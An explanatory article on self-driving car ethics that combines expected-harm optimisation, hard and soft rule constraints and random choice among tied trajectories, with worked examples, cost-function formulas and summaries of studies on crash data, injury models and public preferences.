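# Self-driving car ethics: combining optimisation, fixed rules and random choice between tied options

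## How a self-driving car chooses a path, and what the three-part design adds

Self-driving car ethics is the part of applied ethics about how automated vehicles should treat the people they put at risk. It draws on moral philosophy, control engineering, traffic law and psychology. Much of the literature is about which path the software should take when a collision is unavoidable and every path endangers someone. One possible answer combines three elements that different authors have proposed separately. An optimiser looks for the path with the least expected harm, fixed rules limit what the optimiser may do, and a random draw chooses between the best remaining paths if they are morally tied.

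Self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In California its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same places. The company acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, which makes Waymo's cars look worse by comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers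 fund, also found 68% fewer crashes, as reported by San Vicente (2026) in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents*.

### The planning loop

A self-driving car's software repeats the same cycle many times a second to update the car's path through traffic.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) detect the car's surroundings, and perception software sorts what they detect into classes such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. Prediction software then estimates where each road user could be over the next few seconds, and how probable each possibility is. The planner generates candidate trajectories, which are planned paths with a speed at each moment, so braking hard in lane and braking gently in lane count as different trajectories. It scores each candidate with a cost function, a formula that gives higher scores for things the designers want less of, such as abrupt steering or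 passing close to a person. The planner selects the trajectory with the lowest score, and a controller turns the first part of it into steering, braking and throttle commands. By then the sensors have delivered new measurements, and the cycle repeats.

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) gives a simple case in which a car on a two-lane road meets an obstacle blocking its lane. The car can brake to a stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder. The weights in the formula determine which trajectory has the lowest total penalty. Designers can set a low penalty for crossing the centre line where road markings allow passing, and a high one where a bend hides oncoming traffic. Nobody gets hurt in this example, but whoever sets the weights decides in advance how much risk of meeting an unseen vehicle the car will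 accept to avoid a delay.

The repetition also matters for the ethics, because what looks afterwards like one choice was a series of choices. According to Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, an automated car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty in a changing environment, and never a single black-and-white one. Each decision rests on estimates that the next measurement could overturn, so a car that has begun to swerve can still change its plan a moment later if a pedestrian steps back.

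Errors at each stage also affect the stages after it. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) recounts from the federal investigation that the perception system detected her about six seconds before the collision but kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The prediction and planning software therefore never found a reasonable way to avoid her, and Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking. A better ethical rule in the planner would have helped little, because the planner never received a stable classification to apply it to.

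### Outcomes and prohibitions

The proposals for what the planner should do in an emergency draw on two traditions in moral philosophy. The first, consequentialism, judges an act by its outcomes. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally. A consequentialist would have the car take the path likely to do the least damage, whoever is in the way.

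Deontological ethics holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better result, because they violate someone's rights or breach a duty. A deontologist could accept that mounting the pavement would probably save a life on balance and still deny that a car may drive at a bystander who had no part in the danger.

Gerdes and Thornton, both engineers at Stanford, noticed that consequentialism and deontology each have a close counterpart in control theory. Minimising a cost function is like consequentialist reasoning. A constraint, meaning a condition that every acceptable trajectory must satisfy, works like a deontological prohibition. They concluded that neither is enough alone. A formula that weighed all the injuries a crash might cause would need far more information about the people and vehicles nearby than a car's sensors provide. Rules need less information, but they can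 conflict.

Gerdes and Thornton call such a conflict a dilemma situation, meaning that no available trajectory satisfies every rule and the optimisation problem therefore has no feasible solution. The term covers cases where someone is bound to die, but they stress that milder conflicts are much more common, as when a car can avoid another vehicle only by crossing a double yellow line. Conflicts become more frequent as designers add rules. The software must still choose a trajectory, because the car is already moving. In their scheme, the car follows all the rules whenever it can. When it can't, the software assigns a very large penalty to each violation, larger for the more important rules, and looks for the trajectory with the lowest total penalty.

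### The three-part design

The design under examination here extends that hybrid with a random draw. At the moment of choice it runs as follows.

1. Remove every trajectory that a fixed rule forbids.
2. For each trajectory that is left, calculate the expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, added up over the people affected. Find the lowest value.
3. If no other trajectory comes close to that value, take the one with the lowest expected harm. If one or more do come so close that the difference gives no sufficient reason to prefer either, treat them as tied and draw among them at random, with probabilities stated in advance.

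If the rules forbade every trajectory, the car would have nothing left to optimise, so designers must decide beforehand which rules are hard constraints and which are soft. A hard constraint removes a trajectory however well it scores otherwise. The car may break a soft constraint, but doing so incurs a stated and usually very large penalty. A ban on driving onto an occupied pavement can be a hard constraint, but a ban on endangering anyone cannot be one in an emergency where every path endangers someone.

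The optimiser and the rules come from Gerdes and Thornton, and engineers have run algorithms of this kind on test vehicles. The limits on how the software may treat individuals come largely from ethicists and lawyers. For example, a German government commission declared in 2017 that accident algorithms should not be based on people's personal attributes, as Chen and colleagues note. The random draw comes from philosophical work on when it is fair to distribute a benefit or burden by lottery.

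Gerdes and Thornton's framework combines optimisation with fixed rules but does not use random choice. When rules conflict, the weights assigned to them determine the path. Without random choice, an optimiser still returns an answer even if the scores of two trajectories differ only in the sixth decimal place. If the scores are exactly equal, the result may depend on the order in which the program listed the trajectories. The complete three-part design is a composite of proposals rather than a description of a car on the road.

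### A worked example

In this example, a car's brakes are failing, but it can still steer. Two pedestrians are in its lane, one cyclist is to the left, another is to the right, and a bystander is on the pavement. The car has four options. All the numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, only death counts as harm, so expected harm equals the expected number of deaths.

| Option | People at risk | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths |
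|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Two pedestrians | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Steer left | One cyclist | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Steer right | Another cyclist | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mount the pavement | One bystander | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An optimiser with no rules would drive onto the pavement, but a hard constraint against doing so where people are standing would rule that option out. Of the remaining options, steering right has the lowest expected harm, at 0.30, followed by steering left at 0.31 and staying in lane at 0.50. The system treats options as tied with the best one if their expected harm exceeds its by no more than a set tolerance. If the designers set the tolerance at 0.02 (also an invented figure), left and right are tied, and the car chooses between them at random with equal probability. Staying in lane is too much worse to be included. With a tolerance of 0.005 there would be no tie, and every car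 running this software would steer right whenever it calculated these same values.

In this example, choosing at random between the tied options gives an average of 0.305 expected deaths, 0.005 more than always steering right. The pavement rule causes a much larger increase, raising the lowest available figure from 0.20 to 0.30. Anyone who defends the rule has to explain why protecting the bystander is worth that increase. Staying in lane has the highest total in the last column only because it endangers two pedestrians, each of whom faces a lower risk than either cyclist would.

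### Do dilemma situations occur?

Many engineers regard cases like this one as a distraction. They usually mean the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In August 2026 David Twohig, an engineer who has worked for Waymo, dismissed its application to self-driving cars as a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. On this view, a self-driving car would in theory never get into a position where it couldn't prevent the accident.

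The complaint has been around for a decade. It appeared in the headline of Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) added that such collisions never appear in the news or in judicial decisions, because the combination of circumstances they need is "vanishingly unlikely".

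Some philosophers agree, for more specific reasons. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, summarises two of them. Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response to an unavoidable accident, given how cars behave at the limit of their grip, so there are no alternatives to weigh. Himmelreich points out that a real trolley case requires an unavoidable accident and a car that is still under control. A car with enough control to carry out a planned swerve can generally avoid the accident. The worked example uses failing brakes because they rule out Davnall's preferred response and leave the car steerable but unable to stop, which makes the case possible but not common.

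The crash record supports the engineers on how often such dilemmas occur. Waymo's 95% reduction means about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes three such crashes. In San Francisco, a driver going about 98 mph set off a seven-car chain reaction that killed a person in another vehicle and hit an empty Waymo. Another driver, chased by police, ran a red light and hit two cars, one of them a Waymo, then hit two people on the pavement, seriously injuring one. In the third crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then killed by a hit-and-run driver. The Waymo was not at fault in any of the crashes, and nothing in these accounts suggests that its software had to choose whom to endanger.

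But the same three crashes count against Twohig's stronger claim, because they show that a blameless car can still be in a collision caused by other people's driving. Waymo also lists 24 injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, regardless of fault, or about one per 11 million miles. Even if the software could choose between victims in only a tiny share of these crashes, a large enough fleet would eventually have such a crash.

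Manufacturers tend to say that they build cars to be safe and do not program trolley problems. One method they use is responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping distances that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. But the speaker in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* observes that a car with such rules would still behave in some way once a collision had become unavoidable. That behaviour would follow from design decisions that nobody had made with that case in mind.

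Another reply, which Krügel argues for, is that cars distribute risk among road users all the time, not only in rare emergencies. A car that moves slightly to the left in its lane to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic, so a collision becomes less likely with the cyclist and more likely with an oncoming vehicle. There is almost never a collision, but over tens of thousands of rides a day, the preferred lane position affects who gets hurt. Following distance and the timing of braking also distribute risk, and Chen and colleagues report the philosopher Patrick Lin's view that these, too, are moral choices.

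This reply is stronger for the optimiser and the rules than for the random draw. A car uses the optimiser and the rules on every trip, however rarely it faces a choice between victims. The random draw matters only when two options carry serious and nearly equal risks for different people at the same moment, so the engineers' doubts about how often such choices arise apply most strongly to it.

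## Choosing the path with the least expected harm

On an ordinary trip, most of the optimiser's calculations concern lane-keeping and comfort. Any term for injury goes into the same formula, so the designers have to decide how much weight to give other people's safety relative to smooth driving.

### Building the cost function

Gerdes and Thornton begin with a car that should follow a desired path. The software takes N moments over the next few seconds, predicts the car's distance from the path at each of them, squares the distances and adds them up:

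J = C₁ · Σ e(i)²

J is the total cost, e(i) is the predicted distance from the path at moment i, Σ means the sum over all the moments, and C₁ is a weight that the designers choose. A car that minimised only this sum would turn the wheel sharply to correct every small deviation. A second term therefore charges for steering:

J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The second sum adds up how much the steering angle changes from each moment to the next, and C₂ is its weight. A higher C₂ makes the car steer more gently but lets it drift a little off the path.

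Gerdes and Thornton also suggest, in words, a cost that counts damage to all road users. Written as expected harm, it is:

H = Σ p(k) · s(k)

Here p(k) is the probability that the car hits person k, s(k) is the severity of the injury if it does, and the sum covers everyone at risk, including the car's occupants. The full cost function adds C₃ · H to the other two terms. Google and later Waymo described a similar calculation in patents that Krügel cites. It multiplies the magnitude of each possible bad event by its probability and adds up the results. The patents don't specify who decides the magnitudes.

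Suppose a car passing a cyclist can follow one of two plans. The gentle plan drifts towards the cyclist. Its squared path errors add up to 0.8, it needs 2 degrees of steering movement, and its expected number of deaths is 0.0001. The firm plan's squared path errors add up to 0.05, it needs 8 degrees, and its expected number of deaths is 0.00002. These figures, like the weights in the table, are invented.

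| C₁ (path) | C₂ (steering) | C₃ (harm) | Cost of gentle plan | Cost of firm plan | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 8.5 | Firm |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 12.0 | 16.5 | Gentle |
| 10 | 2 | 10,000 | 13.0 | 16.7 | Gentle |
| 10 | 2 | 100,000 | 22.0 | 18.5 | Firm |

In the third row, the formula includes harm, but the car still chooses the path with five times the risk to the cyclist because the steering is smoother. The choice changes only when C₃ exceeds 56,250.

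Gerdes and Thornton warn that making C₃ orders of magnitude larger than the other costs can make the optimisation numerically unstable and produce rapidly changing commands or extreme manoeuvres. They compare this to Pascal's wager, where the penalty for wrongly disbelieving in God is so great that it determines the choice. This is one reason they would handle collisions with constraints instead.

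In the failing-brakes example, harm dominates the formula. With C₃ set to 100,000, expected deaths alone add between 20,000 and 50,000 to the total for each of the four options, so differences in steering or path error have almost no effect. The optimiser chooses the pavement, which has the fewest expected deaths at 0.20, unless a rule excludes it.

Adding up probability times severity is itself an ethical choice. Krügel describes a choice between endangering one person, who would face a one-half chance of death, and endangering two people, who would each face a one-third chance. The sum is 0.50 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so minimising it means endangering the one person. But utilitarianism allows several ways of evaluating uncertain outcomes, and expected value is only one.

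### Where the numbers come from

Each chance of death in the example is the chance of being hit multiplied by the chance that the impact kills. If half of all impacts were fatal, the bystander's 0.20 would come from a 0.40 chance of being hit, and the two cyclists' 0.30 and 0.31 from chances of 0.60 and 0.62. A real car would need to estimate the probability of a collision, the speed at impact, and the injury that such an impact would cause.

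The planner estimates the probability of a collision by adding up the probabilities of all the predicted paths that would intersect the car's own. This estimate is hard to check because serious collisions are too rare to show whether they happen in 40% of the cases where the planner predicts a probability of 0.40.

Impact speed depends on how much the car can slow down before the collision. A car measures its current speed well, but it has to predict its speed at impact, and it may not know how much grip the road has. Impact speed can be uncertain even after a crash. In *Pedestrian Injury Case Reconstruction through Data Fusion and Machine Learning*, Song compared two ways of reconstructing it and found that they differed by 9 km/h on average, though the comparison covered only four crashes.

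Injury models convert the speed into a probability of injury. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used data from 202 pedestrian crashes to estimate this probability from impact speed and the height of the vehicle's front end. The previous US curve relied on crashes from 1994 to 1998, when large SUVs were much less common. Speed does more damage when the front end is tall, according to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), which is partly why US curves differ from European ones. A manufacturer that used a European curve for an American SUV would therefore misestimate the harm even if it knew the impact speed exactly.

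Injury risk also depends on the type of road user. In *Safe speeds*, Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022) calculated injury risks for people struck by the front of a passenger car. According to a summary by Autoliv, which makes airbags and seat belts, the risk of serious injury is 10% at 25 km/h for pedestrians, 20 to 25 km/h for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 55 km/h for car occupants in a head-on crash. An error of 9 km/h is more than a third of the pedestrian figure.

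Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect sensors. In the simulations reported in *Impact of Vehicle Steering Strategy on the Severity of Pedestrian Head Injury*, head injuries depended mainly on how the pedestrian landed. Landing head first was worst, while landing on the trunk or limbs gave the head some protection. No planner can know before the impact how a pedestrian will land. Speed, turning angle and vehicle type also affected the injuries, so a swerve that fails to avoid someone may still change how badly the car hurts them.

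These errors can change the ranking only if they affect the options differently. If the injury curve overstates every death risk by a fifth, the ranking stays the same. But if the chance of hitting the bystander is 0.65 rather than 0.40, mounting the pavement means 0.325 expected deaths and becomes worse than steering right. It also becomes worse if the kerb slows the car less than planned and the impact is fatal 80% of the time, which gives 0.32 expected deaths. The order of the two cyclists depends on a difference of two percentage points in collision probability, and there is no evidence in the injury research that a car could estimate harm so precisely.

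### The motorcyclist with the helmet

An optimiser can also go wrong when its estimates are right. In a case by the researcher Noah Goodall, which Gerdes and Thornton recount, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Suppose the chance of hitting the chosen rider is 0.5 either way, and an impact kills 40% of riders with helmets and 60% of those without. Aiming for the rider with the helmet gives 0.20 expected deaths and aiming for the other gives 0.30, so the car aims for the one who took precautions. Gerdes and Thornton extend the case to cars, where an optimiser would steer towards the more crashworthy one and its owner would lose part of the protection they had paid for.

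Goodall objects that a policy of hitting the rider with a helmet would discourage helmet use. A consequentialist can reply that the calculation was too narrow, and that designers should compare the effects of whole policies, including their effects on helmet use. The incentive to ride without a helmet is probably weak anyway, because helmets protect riders in every kind of crash and very few crashes would involve a car choosing between two motorcyclists.

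Even if no rider changes their behaviour, it is still unfair for the car to hit someone because they wore a helmet. Designers could deal with this by leaving helmets out of the severity estimate and giving all motorcyclists the same figure, so that the two riders tie. If the car then hit each rider equally often, expected deaths would average 0.25, which is 0.05 more than if it always hit the rider with the helmet.

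Injury models can use a pedestrian's age and sex, because both help predict how badly an impact will injure someone. The most accurate estimate of harm may therefore depend on personal attributes that the German commission wanted to keep out of accident algorithms.

### Occupants and everyone else

If the formula counts everyone equally, the car will sometimes injure its own passengers to spare more people outside. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that owners would appreciate this. They also describe a cost function that gives most of its weight to the occupants. Hitting a pedestrian usually injures the occupants less than hitting another vehicle, so this design could give little weight to pedestrians.

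Under a Google patent on lane position, which Krügel also cites, the car could move away from a truck for its own safety, even if that brought it closer to a small car on the other side. It could instead leave more room for whoever is most vulnerable.

One reply is that the conflict is milder when the outcomes are risks rather than certain deaths. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four online experiments in the United States. Participants took the role of the driver and programmed a car that met five pedestrians in a tunnel. The car could either hit them or swerve into the wall, endangering the driver. The second experiment, with 276 people, set the risk to the pedestrians and the risk to the driver independently at 10%, 50% or 90%. Participants chose the wall more often when the pedestrians' risk was higher, and less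 often when their own risk was higher. In the third, 111 people chose how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car should swerve. The average threshold rose with the risk to the driver but always stayed below it.

That result is weaker support for counting everyone equally than it looks. With five pedestrians, an optimiser that weighted everyone equally would swerve once each pedestrian's risk exceeded a fifth of the driver's. If participants started to swerve only when each pedestrian's risk was just below the driver's, they would be valuing the driver almost five times as much as each pedestrian. In the fourth experiment, with 200 people, participants swerved more often when told that most people in earlier studies had done so. All the choices were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently when buying a car.

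Designers can also consider how much protection the occupants would give up. In the traffic simulations in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planner that counted other road users' risks cut their risk cost by 8.4% to 22.28%, compared with one that counted only the car's own risk. The car's own risk rose slightly, and in everyday driving that increase may be small enough for owners to accept. The choice is much harder when a car in a tunnel must hit either the wall or five pedestrians.

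### Limited sensors, and what people prefer under risk

Every version of the harm term needs information about the people nearby, but according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, deployed systems still fail mainly because of errors in perception and classification. Gerdes and Thornton wrote in 2016 that object recognition might miss a person's posture or which way they are facing. They doubted the value of detailed injury calculations when the objects themselves are uncertain, and suggested that a car should concentrate on avoiding collisions.

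This is a good argument against fine distinctions between people, but it doesn't justify ignoring severity. A planner that minimised only the number of collisions would treat a scrape with a parked car and a high-speed impact with a pedestrian as equally bad. A planner could instead judge severity by coarse categories, such as the type of road user and the impact speed, and leave out whatever the sensors cannot reliably detect.

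Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl tested whether people want a self-driving car's position on the road to depend on more than the probability of a collision. In December 2021 they showed each of 1,807 people in Germany one of 29 traffic scenes, with a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car sideways in 99 steps. The middle position minimised the total probability of a collision, and moving closer to either side raised it at an increasing rate. Any collision would kill everyone involved, so only the number of people and the type of road user differed between the two sides.

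On average, participants moved the car from the middle towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. When the self-driving car was empty, its distance from the fuller vehicle grew by 2.17 steps for each one-unit increase in the ratio of passengers, so going from one against one to five against one moved the car by about nine steps. When participants had to imagine themselves inside the car, the figure was 1.62 steps, which was not significantly different. These participants accepted a slightly higher risk of dying to protect a larger number of strangers. Participants also gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level.

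Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, since 92% of the 108 participants in a follow-up correctly said that the middle position had the lowest collision probability. But the sample was more selective than "representative" suggests. Participants had to answer two control questions correctly to take part, and only 44% of the 4,104 people who started did so, according to the Krügel preprint. Krügel and Uhl recommend repeating the study with money at stake to check that participants identified with the passenger.

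Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, found the same basic result in a survey of almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the large majority weighed severity as well as probability, and they gave cyclists no extra weight beyond that due to their greater vulnerability. Both surveys support including severity in the cost function, but they don't show that people want it multiplied by probability and added up exactly as H requires, since participants could have moved the car in the right direction by more or less than the optimal amount.

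### Learning the objective from data

Researchers can infer the weights from people's judgements instead of choosing them directly. They show people pairs of outcomes, record which outcome each person prefers, and fit a model that predicts the answers. Nobody then has to state how much an injury counts compared with a death, but the car's priorities depend on who answered, what they were shown and how well the model fits.

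Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried this. Their software component takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. Fixed safety terms had a weight of 0.3 in the reward, and a model of human preferences had a weight of 0.7. The preference model gives each course of action a score R, and relates the scores to people's choices as follows:

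P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%.

The data consisted of 200 constructed scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, each described by 40 numbers. Two college raters with no training in ethics supplied the preferences. The researchers compared the program's choices with a utilitarian answer key, which always picked the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The program matched the key in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When it was trained on a reward the researchers wrote, instead of the human preferences, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice and inaction to saving the most people, and that the program learned this preference faithfully.

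The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters cannot represent human morality, and the answer key leaves out the occupants and the probability of injury. The 90.3% figure is the highest value on a training curve, so it is not directly comparable with a test score.

A preference for inaction also explains the errors poorly. The program trained on human preferences never swerved left, which was the correct answer in half of all scenarios, but it sometimes swerved right. Such a preference would make it stay on course more often, but would not explain why it avoided only one side. One of the paper's captions attributes the errors to overfitting, meaning that the preference model had fitted noise in the ratings. If so, the program did not learn the raters' values faithfully. The experiment shows that a learned objective can differ greatly from the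 intended one, and that the cause can be hard to find.

In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), Gros and colleagues argued that designers should keep the objective explicit for this reason. In their proposal, neural networks recognise objects and predict movements, while a separate ethical goal function, which people can read and regulators can review, scores the possible outcomes. Part of their case is that deep learning adapts poorly to new situations, which may become less true as systems improve. Even then, engineers could edit a written function directly if society's values changed or someone found a mistake, whereas a network that has learned its priorities from examples might need retraining.

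The goal function follows a framework called augmented utilitarianism. It aims to minimise harm, defined broadly to take account of who is acting, what they do and how those affected experience it. The weights come from the public. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) estimated them from the choices of 89 people, mostly Dutch university students, and later excluded two of the participants. Each participant compared 24 pairs of outcomes that differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, the victim's stage of life, legality and environmental damage.

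The resulting function has two stages. If one option involves at most minor injury and the other involves serious injury or death, it picks the first. If both fall in the same group, it adds up each option's weights for all six attributes and picks the option with the higher total. The fitted models predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so "society's" weights here average over people who often disagreed.

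The weights for the severe cases can also make the function favour killing someone over severely injuring them. A death scores −0.70, a severe injury +0.46, and a severe traffic violation by the car −1.87 compared with legal driving. If two options are otherwise the same, killing someone while driving legally therefore scores −0.70, while severely injuring them and committing a severe traffic violation scores −1.41. All the participants had said that physical harm should always count, and probably few of them would endorse this result. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, which makes individual weights unreliable, and Gros and colleagues present the function as a first step. Because they published the weights, anyone can find this problem with simple arithmetic before the function is used in a car.

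## Rules that limit the optimiser

The goal function that Gros and colleagues fitted let a traffic violation outweigh a death. Better weights might remove that result, but a designer can also forbid the car to accept a death to avoid a violation. Engineers can write this rule as a hard constraint, a soft constraint or one level of a ranking. The form they choose matters most when the car can't obey every rule.

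### Hard and soft constraints

Let z be a trajectory and J(z) its cost. Each rule j has a function gⱼ(z) that is zero or negative if the trajectory obeys the rule and positive if it breaks it. For a rule to stay at least 1 m from a pedestrian, g could be 1 minus the distance in metres, so passing at 1.5 m gives −0.5 and passing at 0.7 m gives 0.3. With hard constraints, the planner solves:

minimise J(z) subject to gⱼ(z) ≤ 0 for every rule j

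It discards the trajectory that passes at 0.7 m, however smooth or quick it is. With soft constraints, the planner also chooses a number sⱼ for each rule, called a slack variable:

minimise J(z) + Σ wⱼ · sⱼ subject to gⱼ(z) ≤ sⱼ and sⱼ ≥ 0

The slack is the amount by which the car breaks the rule, and the weight wⱼ is the penalty per unit of slack. If the weight is 1,000, passing at 0.7 m adds a penalty of 300.

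Physics makes some limits hard, and designers decide whether the others are. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025) gives an example with three limits. No software can turn the wheels further than the steering mechanism allows. A car could exceed its limit on sideways tyre slip, but might then lose control. It could also leave the road, which is undesirable but sometimes necessary.

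Gerdes and Thornton simulated the effect of this decision on the two-lane road with a blocked lane. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, the car braked to a stop behind the obstacle and could not continue. Stopping may be the safest result for the car alone, but it creates a larger obstacle for everyone behind. With soft boundaries, the car passed on the left when the penalty for crossing the centre line was low and used the shoulder when it was high. A constraint against hitting other vehicles allowed it to pass on the left only when nothing was coming.

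### The collision hierarchy

Gerdes and Thornton also proposed a ranking of collisions, modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human being. Because they doubted that a car could calculate injuries, they wrote their rules in terms of collisions instead:

1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break rule 1.
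3. Do not collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break rule 1 or 2.

The car only has to classify what is in front of it, which Gerdes and Thornton thought feasible with the sensors of 2016. They accepted that the result would sometimes be worse overall. A minor injury to a pedestrian might do society less harm than serious property damage, but the hierarchy never allows the car to choose the injury. They suggested that people might accept this in return for clear rules that put human life first.

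The hierarchy protects pedestrians as a class, but it needs a separate rule to give special protection to a bystander who had no part in the danger. The failing-brakes example shows this gap. Every option there risks hitting a pedestrian or a cyclist, so no trajectory fully satisfies rule 1, and the planner has to compare the amounts of slack. Suppose it measures slack by adding up collision probabilities, and half of all impacts are fatal. The totals are 1.00 for staying in lane, 0.62 for steering left, 0.60 for steering right and 0.40 for mounting the pavement, so the car would mount the pavement.

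Gerdes and Thornton call their scheme a hybrid because it is deontological until the rules conflict and consequentialist after that. The weights therefore matter most when someone is likely to get hurt. The three-part design, by contrast, keeps some prohibitions in force even when rules conflict.

### Why large weights are not a ranking

In the hybrid scheme, a more important rule has a larger weight. This only approximates a ranking. Suppose the top rule has a weight of 1,000 and the lower rule a weight of 1:

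| Trajectory | Violation of top rule | Violation of lower rule | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The planner chooses A, breaking the more important rule to spare the less important one. Under a true ranking, it would choose B. Raising the top weight to 1,000,000 corrects this case, but a violation of 0.000001 would then carry a penalty of 1, and the planner would again break the more important rule. Very large weights also bring back the numerical instability that Gerdes and Thornton warned about.

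*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), from Daimler Truck's self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, shows when a weighted sum gives the same answer as a ranking. The conditions differ for linear and squared penalties.

Suppose a car saves 5 units in other costs for every metre it crosses a boundary. If the penalty is linear with weight w, crossing by x metres has a net cost of (w − 5) · x, so any weight above 5 keeps the car from crossing. With a squared penalty, the net cost is w · x² − 5x, which is lowest at x = 5/(2w). A weight of 1,000 leaves the car 2.5 mm over the boundary, and no finite weight brings the distance to zero. This hardly matters for a lane marking, but if the rule limits the risk to a pedestrian, the car accepts a little more risk than it has to. Hajieghrary and colleagues report that their group's earlier planner,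 described in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), used squared penalties.

With linear penalties, the weight a rule needs depends on how much the car could gain per unit of violation at that moment. In the table, A saves 2 units for a violation of 0.001, so a top weight above 2,000 would have been enough. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated suitable weights for simulated driving with 25 rules in three tiers: safety, law and comfort. Their usual ratio between the tiers was 100:10:1, but the calculated weights were nearly equal in nine of eleven scenario classes. In the scenarios that constrained the weights, comfort needed a weight of at least about 89.

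No single set of these weights worked throughout a simulated drive, and at least half had failed by the next moment tested. Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend monitoring the weighted planner and switching to an exact ranking when the weights may no longer be right, though their monitor caught only some of the failures. Their proof assumes convexity, a mathematical condition that rules out choices between separate gaps, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right.

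### Ranked rules and rulebooks

An exact ranking uses lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order: the second letter matters only between words that share the first. If Vᵢ(z) is the total violation of the rules at level i, the planner solves one problem after another:

V₁* = min V₁(z)

V₂* = min V₂(z) subject to V₁(z) = V₁*

The optimiser continues down the levels and then minimises the ordinary cost J(z) among the remaining trajectories. With three levels, every planning cycle needs four optimisations instead of one. Hajieghrary and colleagues consider this too slow for a car that plans 10 to 100 times a second, which is why engineers use weights.

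Engineers call the repeated planning loop model predictive control. They call the version that solves these ranked problems in every cycle "lexicographic model predictive control". *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes an earlier design that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risk in that order.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a more flexible ranking for the cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. No outcome counts as infeasible, so if all the outcomes are catastrophic, the car should choose the least catastrophic one.

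The scores therefore have to show how badly the car breaks a rule. A speed rule that gave a score of 1 to any speed above 45 km/h would treat 46 and 90 km/h alike, so Censi and colleagues measure the time spent above the limit and can multiply it by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that can't avoid hitting a pedestrian would then slow down as much as possible.

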